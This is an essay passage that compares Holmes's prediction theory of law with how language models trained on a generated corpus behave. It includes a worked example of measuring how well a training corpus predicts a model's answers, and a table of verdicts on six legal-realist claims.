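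The prediction theory applies only to someone who can suffer a penalty and changes plans to avoid it. A trained model isn't in this position when it answers a question about oysters. It tends to reproduce the pattern in the corpus without working out what would happen to it if it left out the warning, and it would do so even if nobody ever checked its answers.

Hart's joke comes close to describing how a language model works, because the model generates its response by predicting how that response will continue. A judge who decided cases by predicting her own decisions could never decide that her prediction was legally wrong. A model can write that its previous answer was mistaken, but it also generates that sentence by predicting what text comes next.

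Other people do have Holmes's reason to predict. A company that plans to use the trained model in a cooking app wants to know what the model will tell people about raw eggs, just as Holmes's bad man wants to know what the courts will do. Holmes thought prediction would be worth attempting even if a whimsical, despotic emperor had to approve every decision, because the emperor's rulings would still contain some order. A corpus written by one generator is easier to study than those rulings, because the generator's habits are probably more regular.

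The developer can measure how well the corpus predicts the model's conduct. Before the trained model responds to 200 new situations, one person predicts its answers from the specification alone, and another predicts them after reading a sample of the corpus. Suppose the model then warns in 120 cases. Someone who guessed "warning" every time would get 120 right. If the specification reader gets 110 right and the corpus reader gets 150, reading the examples led to 40 more correct predictions than reading the specification. The corpus reader's 50 mistakes show how far the model departs from what its corpus leads people to expect.

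A developer can ask the finished model about raw eggs as often as necessary, whereas the bad man can't try his case a thousand times before deciding what to do. Testing the model usually predicts its behavior better than studying its training data. The corpus is more useful earlier, when the developer can prevent a problem before paying for training. It can also suggest what to test later. An auditor who notices the warnings to beginners would know to ask the trained model the same questions as a beginner and as an expert.

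### Verdicts on the six claims

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read decisions as well as rules | Holds | A generator can depart from a rule in ways that only its examples reveal, although several rules may fit the same examples. |
| Rules leave outcomes open | Holds for borderline examples | General words allow several readings, but many situations come out the same under all of them. |
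| Decisions respond to facts more than to doctrine | Depends on the generator | A developer can change one fact or the rule and compare the effects. |
| Opinions rationalize results reached otherwise | Holds for explanation but not for training | A stated reason may not have produced the answer, yet it can still shape the trained model. |
| The judge's character explains decisions | Holds in a changed form | A generator has habits from training in place of a life history, and a swap can expose those that other models don't share. |
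| Law is a prediction of what courts will do | Fails for the trained model, holds for people who study it | The model reproduces a pattern without considering penalties, while people can use the corpus to predict its conduct imperfectly. |
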